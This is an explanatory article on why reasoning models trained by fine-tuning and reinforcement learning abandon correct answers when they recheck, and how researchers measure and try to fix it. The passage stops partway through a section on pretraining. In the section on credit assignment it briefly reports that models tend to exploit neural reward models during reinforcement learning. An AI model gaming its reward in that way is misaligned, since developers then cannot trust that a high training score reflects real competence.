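# Why training makes reasoning models second-guess correct answers, and how training can fix it

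## How reasoning models are trained, and what abandoning a correct answer means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called the reasoning trace, can run to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Models that write such traces do much better at mathematics, programming and science. In part of the trace, the model checks its results and sometimes corrects them, but sometimes the checking leads it to abandon a correct answer. The trace below is an invented example for the question "How many multiples of 4 lie between 10 and 50?"

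> The first multiple is 12 and the last is 48. That is a distance of 36, or 9 steps of 4, so counting both ends there are 10 multiples. The answer is 10. Wait, let me check that. From 12 to 48 is 36, and 36 divided by 4 is 9. I added one by mistake. The answer is 9.

The right answer is 10. A *candidate answer* is any answer the model states before it finishes, like the 10 here, and the *first correct solution* is the text up to and including the first correct candidate answer. *Rechecking* is any reasoning after a candidate answer that tests, repeats or questions it, which here is everything from "Wait" onwards. *Abandonment* means the model reached the correct answer at some point but gave a wrong final answer, as it did here.

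Most experiments on abandonment test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on mathematics problems. These models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to the largest commercial systems.

### The stages of training

Three kinds of training could have put that "wait" into the model.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Some of that text shows people, or other models, working through problems and correcting themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on an influential open-weight reasoning model, that the pretraining text contained a significant amount of reasoning and that some of the web pages in it included answers written by OpenAI's models.

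Next, developers fine-tune the model on problems paired with complete example traces, training it to reproduce the traces token by token. If a stronger model wrote the traces, this is called *distillation*. DeepSeek used it to train a family of much smaller models on R1's traces. A model trained this way can learn the same style of rechecking without any reinforcement learning of its own.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes the tokens in traces that end in a correct answer more likely. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an *outcome reward*.

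R1 went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice. It was first fine-tuned on a small "cold-start" set of curated traces, then trained with a long run of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says the set contained thousands of traces, while the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says more than 100,000. The second fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, and was followed by a last round of reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, the four successive checkpoints scored 59.0, 74.0, 78.1 and 79.8 percent. We can't tell from these scores at which stage R1 began abandoning correct answers, because a wrong answer counts the same whether or not the trace had the right one along the way.

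Repeating fine-tuning and reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell which stage caused a habit. DeepSeek built the second fine-tuning set by sampling traces from the model just after reinforcement learning and keeping the good ones, so a habit that reinforcement learning had strengthened could reappear in the fine-tuning examples. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the frontier recipe as a loop in which each stage collects training data for the next.

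DeepSeek also trained a sibling model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning on the pretrained model. R1-Zero's use of "wait" rose suddenly during training, so the habit can develop without a separate round of fine-tuning on example traces. But reinforcement learning may not have created the habit from nothing, given what the pretraining text contained.

The order of the stages has not changed since. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning the dominant recipe, and both *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026) describe pipelines that follow it. GLM-5's developers add a newer method, on-policy distillation, as a final refinement. The student model writes its own traces and is trained to match a teacher model's probabilities at each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes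 fine-tuning a set of specialist models, training each with reinforcement learning, and then using on-policy distillation to merge more than ten of them into one model. The distillation replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for the previous version. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation worked better than reinforcement learning alone for a model of that size. If a model trained this way rechecks too much, it may have learned the habit from its teacher, in which case the stage that needs fixing is in the teacher's training.

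### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A widely used algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. With an outcome reward, it handles one problem as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ traces for the problem. DeepSeekMath's developers sampled 64, R1's sampled 16.
2. A checker gives each trace a reward $r$, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
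3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The quotient is the trace's *advantage*, $A$.
5. It applies that one number to every token of the trace. A positive advantage pushes the tokens towards being more likely, a negative one towards being less likely.

In symbols, for trace $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

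If two traces in a group of four for the multiples-of-4 problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the correct traces and −1 for the incorrect ones.

| Trace | What it contains | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reaches 10 and stops | 1 | +1 |
| B | Reaches 10, rechecks three times, ends on 10 | 1 | +1 |
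| C | Uses a wrong method throughout, ends on 12 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Reaches 10, writes "wait", ends on 9 | 0 | −1 |

(The round numbers depend on dividing by $G$ inside the standard deviation, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) writes it out. Code that divides by $G-1$ gives about ±0.87.)

If only one of the four traces is correct, it gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, each correct trace gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so training reinforces a rare success on a hard problem much more strongly than a routine success on an easy one. If all four traces are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from that group. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing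 by zero in this case.

The algorithm limits the size of each update. For every token, it divides the probability under the updated model by the probability under the model that wrote the trace, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Once the ratio leaves a set band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. DeepSeekMath's version also averages over the tokens of each trace, so a token in a long trace counts for less than one in a short trace, but the sign of its advantage stays the same.

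The reward of 1 or 0 is a slight simplification too. R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format, meaning whether the model put its reasoning inside designated markers. R1's first round of reinforcement learning added a reward for keeping to one language. None of these rewards depends on whether a given recheck was needed.

In step 5, the three useless rechecks in trace B get the same +1 as the solution, and the sentences in trace D that correctly derived 10 get the same −1 as the "wait" that led away from it. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate from each point in a trace how well the trace will turn out, and so gives each token its own advantage. GRPO drops that network to save memory and computation, and uses the group mean as its baseline. As *FIPO* (2026) explains, this gives every step in a trace the same credit regardless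 of what the step contributed.

*Credit assignment* means deciding which parts of a trace deserve the reward or the blame. GRPO with an outcome reward doesn't do this within a trace, but gives every part the same credit. DeepSeekMath also tests a variant in which a trained reward model scores each reasoning step. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models to train R1-Zero on reasoning problems because it had found that models tend to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. We need experiments, not just the arithmetic, to tell how much uniform credit increases rechecking.

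### Redundant reasoning and abandonment

Suppose that after "Wait, let me check that", the model in the invented trace had instead listed 12, 16, 20 and so on, counted ten numbers, and ended on 10. The check would have used some tokens without changing the answer. This is *redundant reasoning*, and trace B in the table is another example.

Rechecking does not in itself favor any of these outcomes. It can also start from a wrong candidate answer and either correct it, which is the reason to want rechecking, or leave it wrong. A trace that leaves the correct answer and later returns to it also does not count as abandonment, because the final answer is right.

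Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, make the distinction formal. They split a trace into steps $u_1, \dots, u_N$, cut it off after each step, and make the model reply at once. The reply is a *forced answer*, $\hat{y}_i$. Let $y$ be the correct answer and $\tau$ the first step after which the forced answer is correct. Then:

- if $\tau$ exists and $\hat{y}_N = y$, the reasoning after $\tau$ is what they call verbose overthinking (redundant reasoning);
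- if $\tau$ exists and $\hat{y}_N \neq y$, it is harmful overthinking (abandonment).

This definition is a little wider than the everyday one. A forced answer can be correct before the trace has stated any candidate answer, and in their tests it was often correct with no reasoning at all. The definition would therefore include some cases where the model dropped a correct first guess it had never written down. Any figure for how often abandonment happens depends on whether it is based on stated or forced answers.

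Much of the literature uses "overthinking" for both redundant reasoning and abandoning a correct answer. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), it means the tokens that come after the model first reaches its own final answer, and across five models these made up 41 to 52 percent of all reasoning tokens. This figure measures redundant reasoning, because the count starts when the model first reaches its final answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In the invented trace, the count would start when the model arrives at 9, so it would not show that the model had abandoned 10.

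*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) uses "overthinking" for nearly the opposite case. In its scheme, GPT-5 sorts errors into four types, and "overthinking" is the type in which the model finds the correct solution but does not commit to it. Hu and colleagues group redundancy and loss of accuracy together. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, writing that reasoning past a correct answer may use more compute or may lead the model away from that answer. They also observe that successful traces repeat their answers more often than unsuccessful traces for the same problem. Since the successful traces ended correctly, this is again evidence about redundancy.

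Findings about trace length can cause the same confusion. Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy rises with trace length, peaks, and then falls, and in which wrong answers tend to follow longer traces than right ones. Models that often abandoned correct answers would produce this pattern, but so would models that never did, if hard problems led to both long traces and wrong answers.

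The distinction between verbose and harmful overthinking matters partly because the same fix doesn't seem to work for both. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped traces early, they cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking. One plausible explanation is that stopping early mostly shortens traces that had already settled on an answer and were never at risk of abandoning it. Their main experiments used models that reason about images, but they also found harmful overthinking in language-only models (Qwen3 and InternS1, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions). Showing that a training fix halves the length of traces doesn't show that it stops models from abandoning correct answers. Testing that requires counting the traces that reached the right answer and then lost it, before and after the fix.

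### Four candidate causes

There are four main suspects for why training would produce a model that does this:

- Fine-tuning on traces full of "wait" and "let me check" may teach the model to write these phrases without teaching it when a check is worthwhile.
- The model may be poor at telling a correct solution from an incorrect one, so that some of its checks replace a right answer with a wrong one.
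- An outcome reward gives rechecking in a successful trace the same credit as the reasoning that solved the problem, and so may encourage rechecking that contributed nothing.
- Training on problems so hard that the first candidate answer is usually wrong may instil a readiness to discard first answers, which then misfires on the easier problems that users bring.

More than one of these can apply to the same model. For instance, a distilled model may have copied its rechecking phrases from a teacher that learned them under an outcome reward, and it may also be bad at judging its own solutions.

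## How to measure how often a model abandons a correct answer

Researchers can estimate how often a model abandons correct answers by checking whether traces that ended wrong were right at an earlier point. They can record every candidate answer the model states in the trace, or interrupt the trace at chosen points and make the model answer immediately. Both methods need problems whose answers a program can check. Published rates range from about 2 percent to 33 percent, and much of that spread seems to come from differences in the methods and problems used.

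### Extracting the answers a model states

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, give a full recipe for reading candidate answers out of a trace:

1. Split the trace at its line breaks and number the lines.
2. Give the problem and the numbered trace to a second language model (they used gpt-oss-120b). Ask it to list every line that states an answer to the question, with the value. It doesn't have to solve the problem or judge the answer, only to understand what the question asks for.
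3. Let it finish a trivial last step. If the question asks for the remainder of N after division by 1,000 and a line gives N = 123456, it records 456.
4. Mark each recorded value right or wrong with a rule-based checker.
5. Compare each value with the next one, and look at the final answer.

A trace counts as abandonment only if at least one recorded value is right and the final answer is wrong. For the invented trace about multiples of 4, the extractor should record 10 and then 9. But it could mistakenly record the 9 in "9 steps of 4", which is an intermediate result.

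Four annotators checked 426 recorded candidates from 100 traces and agreed with the extractor on about 94 percent of them. They saw only the recorded candidates, so the check doesn't measure how many the extractor missed. The procedure also can't detect an answer that the model could have given but didn't write down, and it treats "So the answer is 5?" the same as a firm conclusion.

Kang and colleagues applied this to eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 traces per model from five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90 percent of rechecks (here, the text between one candidate answer and the next) left the answer unchanged, and in most cases under 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidates, but the models generated 16.8 to 47.8 percent of their tokens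 after the first candidate.

It would be easy to conclude from this that abandonment is negligible, but the figures don't show that. The difference between final and first accuracy is a net figure:

$$\text{final} - \text{first} = \text{share corrected} - \text{share lost}$$

A 2-point gain in accuracy could mean that rechecking corrected 2 percent of traces and spoiled none, or that it corrected 8 percent and made 6 percent wrong. The share of rechecks that change nothing also reveals little about how often a model abandons a correct answer, because a model that confirms a right answer eight times and drops it on the ninth recheck adds eight harmless rechecks to the count and one harmful one. Some models do repeat themselves that much. Magistral-Small stated an average of 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500, the easiest of the five benchmarks, and 3.9 on AIME 2024.

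When a model's final answers are less accurate than its first ones, the drop in accuracy gives a minimum for how often it abandons a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AMC problems fell from 92.8 to 90.7 percent, so at least 2.1 percent of its traces (about seven of 332) started with the right answer and didn't finish with it. The minimum was 1.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on AIME 2024, and 0.6 percent even for the 685-billion-parameter R1-0528 on AMC. The true rates could be higher, and measuring them requires counting individual traces.

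### Forcing an answer at fixed points

Forcing produces an answer at every chosen point, whether or not the model has stated one. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, do it as follows:

1. Sample a trace with the usual settings, up to a limit of 4,096 tokens.
2. Every 512 tokens, copy the trace so far. In the copy, close the reasoning section, add the words "Final Answer" and open an answer box.
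3. Let the model fill the box, choosing the most likely token each time, for at most 48 tokens. The original trace carries on as if nothing had happened.
4. Check each forced answer against the known one, counting anything unreadable as wrong.
5. If the trace reaches the token limit without an answer, force one there and treat it as final.
6. Count the trace as abandonment if a forced answer at or before 2,048 tokens is right and the final answer is wrong.

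Caldarella and colleagues probe much more densely. They cut the trace at every line break and test every resulting prefix, including the empty one. They follow each prefix with "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and an open answer box.

A forced answer is partly a product of the interruption. When Zhou and colleagues cut 160 traces short and closed the reasoning section without asking for an answer, the model gave none in 69 percent of cases, and in most of those it went back to reasoning. When it did answer unprompted, that answer and the forced one were either both right or both wrong 85.7 percent of the time. A forced answer can also fail to predict the final one. After the researchers planted a misleading hint, most answers forced at that point were wrong, yet most of the traces still ended correctly. Switching from the most likely token to random sampling made almost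 no difference.

Fixed points also miss whatever happens between them. In one set of 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues found 5 cases of abandonment when they forced an answer every 1,024 tokens, 5 at every 512, and 7 at every 256. In the two new cases, a correct answer had appeared and disappeared between the wider-spaced points. Adding points can only raise the count, so a rate means little without the spacing used. A trace that finishes before the first point can't count as a case of abandonment.

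### Why the published rates differ

Caldarella and colleagues report these abandonment rates, as percentages of all questions, for five models that reason about images:

| Model | AI2D (science diagrams) | VMCBench (multiple choice) | MMStar (multiple choice) | MathVista (visual mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| MM-Eureka | 5.0 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
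| VL-Rethinker | 7.1 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| R1-VL | 7.8 | 8.8 | 12.3 | 14.2 |

R1-VL's rate was 15.7 percent on MathVerse and 23.3 percent on MathVision, two other sets of mathematics problems with pictures. The text-only models had high rates too. Qwen3 abandoned a correct answer on 22.1 percent of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and InternS1 did so on 20.3 percent. Both had a rate of 33.3 percent on AIME 2025, but that figure is rough because the competition has only 30 problems.

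Zhou and colleagues get rates about a tenth of that. Their best estimate comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, which wrote eight traces for each of 367 MATH-500 problems and abandoned a correct answer in 100 of the 2,936 traces, or 3.4 percent. Five other models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters had rates between 1.9 and 3.4 percent on the same benchmark. On the harder OlympiadBench, the 1.5-billion model's rate was 3.8 percent. Allowing traces to run to 16,384 tokens raised its rate from 2.5 to 3.3 percent, so the short token limit explains little of the gap.

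Images account for some of the abandonment that Caldarella and colleagues measured. They had another model compare each trace that ended up abandoning a correct answer with its last correct prefix and classify the error made in between. For ThinkLite-VL on AI2D, 64.5 percent were visual errors, such as miscounting objects the model had earlier counted correctly. Text-only models can't make visual errors, but their abandonment rates of 20 to 33 percent were still far above any that Zhou and colleagues found, so modality can't be the main reason the two studies' results differ.

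Harder problems may be part of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues did test their smallest model on AIME 2024 and found no abandonment in 120 traces, but only 12 of those traces contained a correct early answer. With so few, seeing none is compatible with a true abandonment rate of 25 percent among such traces.

The number of probes probably matters more. A trace of 4,096 tokens gets at most eight forced answers under the 512-token scheme. Qwen3's traces on AIME 2025 averaged 372.5 lines, and Caldarella and colleagues probed every one. Each probe is another chance to be right by luck, and their definition counts a lucky answer followed by a wrong final answer as abandonment. Suppose a model guesses afresh at every probe on a question with four options. It has a 25 percent chance of being right on a single probe, but a 90 percent chance of being right at least once in eight. If the final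 answer is also a guess, three quarters of the traces with a lucky answer end wrong and are counted as abandonment, although the model never knew the answer. Real forced answers change far less from one line to the next than these guesses do, so the real inflation is smaller.

Caldarella and colleagues tested whether lucky guesses were driving their rates by comparing question formats. Guessing works better on multiple-choice questions, so luck should make models appear to abandon correct answers more often on those. But among questions that a model got right at some prefix, the trace ended wrong for 11% of the multiple-choice questions and 24% of the free-form ones. This is decent evidence that luck doesn't fully explain the rates, but it isn't conclusive. They pooled questions across benchmarks, and if the free-form ones were also harder, difficulty could produce the same difference.

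In the data from Zhou and colleagues, the measured rate of abandonment depends heavily on the definition. In a single run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model over the 367 problems, 10.9 percent of traces had a correct forced answer followed at some point by a wrong one, but most of these traces recovered. Under the standard definition, 2.7 percent counted as abandonment. The rate fell to 2.2 percent when the researchers also required two consecutive correct forced answers with the same value. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the three rates were 9.9, 3.4 and 1.1 percent, so the stricter rule removed two thirds of the cases that met the standard definition.

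Anyone trying to fix a model should probably use that stricter rule, or count only stated candidates, because training couldn't have taught the model to keep a correct guess that lasted only one line. The looser count is still useful as an upper estimate.

### Testing whether continuing really loses the answer

A single trace might have gone wrong by chance. Several continuations from the same point are needed to show whether the model tends to lose the answer from there.

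Zhou and colleagues frame this with two probabilities. At point $t$ in a trace, $\pi_t$ is the probability that an answer forced now is correct, and $\Phi_t$ is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model keeps going. Stopping at $t$ therefore changes expected accuracy by

$$\pi_t - \Phi_t$$

Suppose two traces each have a 50 percent chance of ending correctly, but an answer forced now would be right 75 percent of the time in the first and 25 percent in the second. Stopping now would improve accuracy only in the first trace and would reduce it in the second. A common shortcut is to train a classifier to predict whether a trace will end correctly, then watch for a drop in the predicted probability. This can't distinguish the two traces, because the classifier estimates only $\Phi_t$, the chance of ending correctly. An accurate estimate already includes the chance that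 the model will abandon its answer later, so on average it stays level even when continuing does harm.

To measure the gap directly, Zhou and colleagues found the first point in each of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces where a forced answer was correct, and kept the 379 points that fell within the first 2,048 tokens. They ignored how the traces ended, because picking points from traces known to have failed would exaggerate the loss. From each point, they sampled four new continuations with the same settings and the remaining token budget.

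The forced answer was correct at all 379 points, and 96.4 percent of the continuations ended correctly, so continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations ended correctly at 348 of the points. At least two of the four ended incorrectly at 13 points, and all four did at three of those.

Twelve of the 379 points came from traces that had originally ended in a wrong answer. New continuations from those points kept the correct answer only 47.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent from the other points. The model was therefore more likely to abandon the answer from these twelve points, but the original failures were also partly chance, because nearly half of the new continuations kept it.

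The same concentration appears in the eight traces per problem. Ten of the 367 problems produced 40 percent of all the abandonment. On five problems, the model abandoned a correct answer in at least five of its eight traces, which would almost never happen if every problem had the same risk. Someone diagnosing a model can start by reading the traces from those few problems. The concentration also makes a rate based on one trace per problem unreliable, since a small benchmark may happen to contain several such problems or none.

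### The survivorship error

Plots of accuracy against trace length usually average over the traces still running at each length. Easy problems finish early, mostly with correct answers, so the hard ones remain at longer lengths. The downward slope that often appears at the long end therefore doesn't prove that long reasoning ruins good answers, though people sometimes read it that way.

Suppose there are ten traces, six on easy problems and four on hard ones. At 1,000 tokens, all ten are still running, and forced answers are correct for all six easy problems and one hard one. The easy traces then finish. By 3,000 tokens, a second hard trace also gives a correct forced answer.

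| Tokens | Traces still running | Correct forced answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 3,000 | 4 | 2 | 50% |

Accuracy has dropped by 20 points, yet no trace lost a correct answer and one gained one.

Zhou and colleagues split such a change into two parts. Write $a(T \mid S)$ for the accuracy of answers forced at $T$ tokens, among the traces still running at $S$ tokens. For a shorter length $T$ and a longer one $T'$:

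$$a(T' \mid T') - a(T \mid T) = \big[a(T' \mid T') - a(T \mid T')\big] + \big[a(T \mid T') - a(T \mid T)\big]$$

The first bracket compares the same traces at two lengths, so it measures how the extra reasoning changed their accuracy. The second measures the effect of other traces finishing and dropping out of the average. In the example, the accuracy of the four hard traces rose from 25 to 50 percent, a change of +25 percentage points. Excluding the easy traces lowers the accuracy at 1,000 tokens from 70 to 25 percent, a change of −45 points. The total change is therefore −20 points.

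The real curves behave the same way. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's still-running traces fell by 8.3 points. Changed answers raised it by 8.5 points, while the loss of traces that finished lowered it by 16.8. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, with changed answers adding 20.0 and the loss of finished traces subtracting 24.4. The pattern held in all six models the researchers tried. It also held with a limit of 16,384 tokens, though the improvement from changed answers was then too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

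Sorting finished traces by length doesn't avoid the error. When the researchers did that, accuracy dropped 9.1 points for every extra 512 tokens, but most of the drop came from traces that hit the token limit without answering. Among traces that ended on their own, the drop was 2.4 points.

The first bracket is again a net figure, wrong answers corrected minus right answers lost, so a positive value doesn't rule out abandonment. It includes the 3.4 percent of abandoned traces. But the split does mean that a falling curve can't be used as evidence of abandonment. Caldarella and colleagues plot how likely a trace is to be correct at increasing distances from its first correct prefix, and the probability drops to about 0.2 after roughly 100 lines. Their image-reasoning traces averaged about 17 lines, so the ones that continued for another 100 must have been unusual, and selection may explain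 some of that drop too.

### How much accuracy stopping could recover

A stopping rule with access to the correct answer could end each trace the first time a forced answer is correct, and let the trace run to its end if that never happens. Every trace in which the model abandoned a correct answer would then end correctly, and the other results would stay the same, so the rule's accuracy would equal the ordinary accuracy plus the abandonment rate. No real rule using the same forced answers can be more accurate.

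Zhou and colleagues found that this ceiling is low. The all-knowing rule raised accuracy by 1.8 points, from 77.3 to 79.1 percent, on 110 held-out traces from the 1.5-billion model, and by 2.5 points, from 77.5 to 80.0 percent, on 80 traces from the 7-billion model. The entire gain in each set came from two abandoned traces, the only ones it contained, so the confidence intervals for the gains run from 0 to 4.5 points and from 0 to 6.2 points. The rule also saved 39 percent of the tokens.

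Caldarella and colleagues get a much higher ceiling with the same kind of rule. Accuracy rises from 55.8 to 77.9 percent for Qwen3 on GPQA, and from 58.3 to 91.7 percent on AIME 2025. But a rule that uses the answer key also keeps every lucky guess. Qwen3 answered 37.0 percent of GPQA questions correctly with no reasoning, when blind guessing among four options would get 25 percent. Lucky early answers can't be identified without the answer key, so a good part of this gain may be unachievable without it.

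Real stopping rules have tended to lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues replayed 44 versions on the 1.5-billion model's traces, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping as soon as two consecutive forced answers agreed lowered accuracy from 77.3 to 65.5 percent. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first stated candidate, which used 29.9 percent fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. They then trained a classifier to identify problems where the model should be allowed a third candidate, which reduced the loss to 2.9 points. A rule that stops at the first answer also prevents the model from correcting that answer when it is wrong.

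Caldarella and colleagues tried ending a trace once its forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of lines. Waiting for five lines cut the average trace from 17.2 lines to 8.9, and waiting for two cut it to 5.1. Abandonment rose from 10.1 percent to 18.4 percent with the five-line rule and 14.1 percent with the two-line rule, but the size of that rise is doubtful. Accuracy plus abandonment gives the share of traces that were right at some point, and this share went from 76.6 to 82.7 percent with the five-line rule. Stopping traces early can't increase that share, so the stopped runs must have used new traces or a different way of counting. The fall in accuracy, from 66.5 percent to 64.3 with the five-line rule and 63.2 with the two-line rule, is stronger evidence that this kind of stopping didn't save more correct answers than it lost.

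The ceiling also applies to training. If a model abandons correct answers in 3 percent of its traces, a fix that only prevents abandonment can add at most 3 points of accuracy. Any further gain has to come from solving more problems in the first place or correcting more wrong answers.

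## Learning to write "wait" from example traces

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces teaches a student model to write "wait" and "let me double-check" about as often as the teacher did, and in similar places. This happens whether or not the student can detect the errors that prompted the teacher's phrases. The student could therefore recheck a right answer just because the preceding text resembles text that the teacher rechecked.

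### How fine-tuning copies a phrase

For a problem $q$ and a teacher's trace with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, fine-tuning lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. A "wait" counts in this sum exactly as a digit or a comma does, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the teacher had a good reason for writing it.

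In the multiples-of-4 problem, the teacher's trace might read "The answer is 9. Wait, that's the number of steps, so I need to add one." Here the teacher caught a real error. Fine-tuning on this trace makes the student more likely to write "Wait" after a sentence like "The answer is 9." When the student later solves a similar problem correctly and writes "The answer is 10," the wording is almost the same, so "Wait" is again a likely next token. To avoid writing it there, the student would have to work out that 9 was wrong and 10 is right.

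Now suppose the training traces contain 100 candidate answers:

| Teacher's candidate answers | Number | Followed by "wait" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Right | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 26 | 26% |

A student can reproduce both rates if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as the teacher does. If it can't distinguish them at all, it minimizes its loss by giving "wait" a probability of 26 percent after every candidate, so it rechecks right answers 2.6 times as often as the teacher and wrong answers less than a third as often.

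The student could also copy how often the teacher changes its answer after "wait" without learning when a change is needed. If the teacher corrects all 18 of the wrong answers it rechecks, about 69 percent of its rechecks end in a changed answer. A student that can't judge its answers would change them just as often, including when they were right. Developers usually keep only traces that end correctly, which removes examples of the teacher abandoning a right answer for a wrong one. But a student trained on the remaining traces can still learn to overturn right answers, even if the teacher overturned only wrong ones.

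Real students have some ability to judge their answers, so they should fall between these extremes. *OPD-Aha* (2026) found that one student became more selective about where it favoured these words during on-policy distillation. Early in training, the probability of reflection words rose at every position checked. Later it stayed high just before reflections and fell back at the other positions. The student was a model that reasons about images, and its training target included corrections at particular points, so ordinary fine-tuning may not produce the later drop.

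Copying can also take the phrases away. In some kinds of self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with the correct answer added to its prompt. Its reasoning is more direct because it has the answer, and the student copies the directness without having the answer. *AMR-SD* (2026) reports that this compresses the student's reflection. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) found a drop from 3.6 reflection words per response to 2.2 when Qwen3-4B went through one such method, though nearly all of it came from one benchmark of three. (Counts like these aren't comparable across papers. The base model in *AMR-SD* averaged 140.9 markers per trace.)

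### Training on altered traces

If students copy the form of a recheck separately from its function, altering the training traces should change one without the other. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which almost never wrote checking phrases beforehand, on 4,618 correct traces that QwQ-32B-Preview had written for mathematics problems. They then trained fresh copies of the model on altered traces. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks and, in the last column, the number of checking phrases per reply on AIME 2024.

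| Training traces | Accuracy (%) | Checking phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 56.7 | 0 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 | 143 |
| Different traces, all with wrong final answers | 63.1 | – |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | – |
| All checking phrases removed | 63.0 | – |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | 90 |
| 67% of steps replaced by steps from other traces | 52.0 | 165 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 210 |

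The phrase list includes common words such as "but" and "hmm", which inflates the counts. The counts also vary between evaluations, and elsewhere the paper gives 261 for the unaltered traces.

Shuffling the steps in the traces shows most clearly that a student can learn to write checking phrases without gaining accuracy. The student trained on shuffled traces wrote more of these phrases than the one trained on intact traces, yet it scored no better than the model before fine-tuning. Over 92 percent of its replies opened with something like "wait" or "alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The student was probably copying its training data accurately. The researchers had split the traces at points where the teacher backtracked or checked itself, so many of the steps must have begun with such a phrase, and shuffling would often have put one of them first.

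Removing the phrases did little harm. The student trained without any of them lost 3.3 points, which may be noise, since removing half of them lowered the score by 0.4 points and removing a fifth lowered it by 4.0. So a student can do without most of these words, but it may still need the checking, because rechecks can remain in a trace after words like "wait" are removed. Deleting whole steps did much more damage, although it also made the traces shorter.

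Filtering out traces with wrong final answers may still be worthwhile, even though training on them lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. Some of these traces presumably reached the right answer and then abandoned it, and fine-tuning on those would directly teach the model to do the same. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and phrase counts, so their results can't show whether this happened.

Student models also copy the amount of rechecking in their training traces. Kang and colleagues found that models trained on traces with six candidate answers wrote about 5,600 more tokens after their first candidate than models trained on traces with one.

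A small number of extreme traces may cause much of the harm. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes a set of distilled traces in which 95 percent had fewer than 10 reflection markers and 1 percent had more than 50. The developers pruned traces with more than 25 markers, and the trained model then fell into endless loops less often and answered more accurately. Looping endlessly is a different failure from abandoning a correct answer, but counting markers is an easy check to run on any distillation set.

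### Reflective phrases in pretraining

Fine-tuning may be strengthening something that was already there. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. The main test worked as follows:

1. Take a question with a correct worked solution.
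2. Plant small errors in the solution so that it leads to a wrong answer.
3. Add the word "Wait," to the end.
4. Let the checkpoint continue, and see whether it reaches the right answer.

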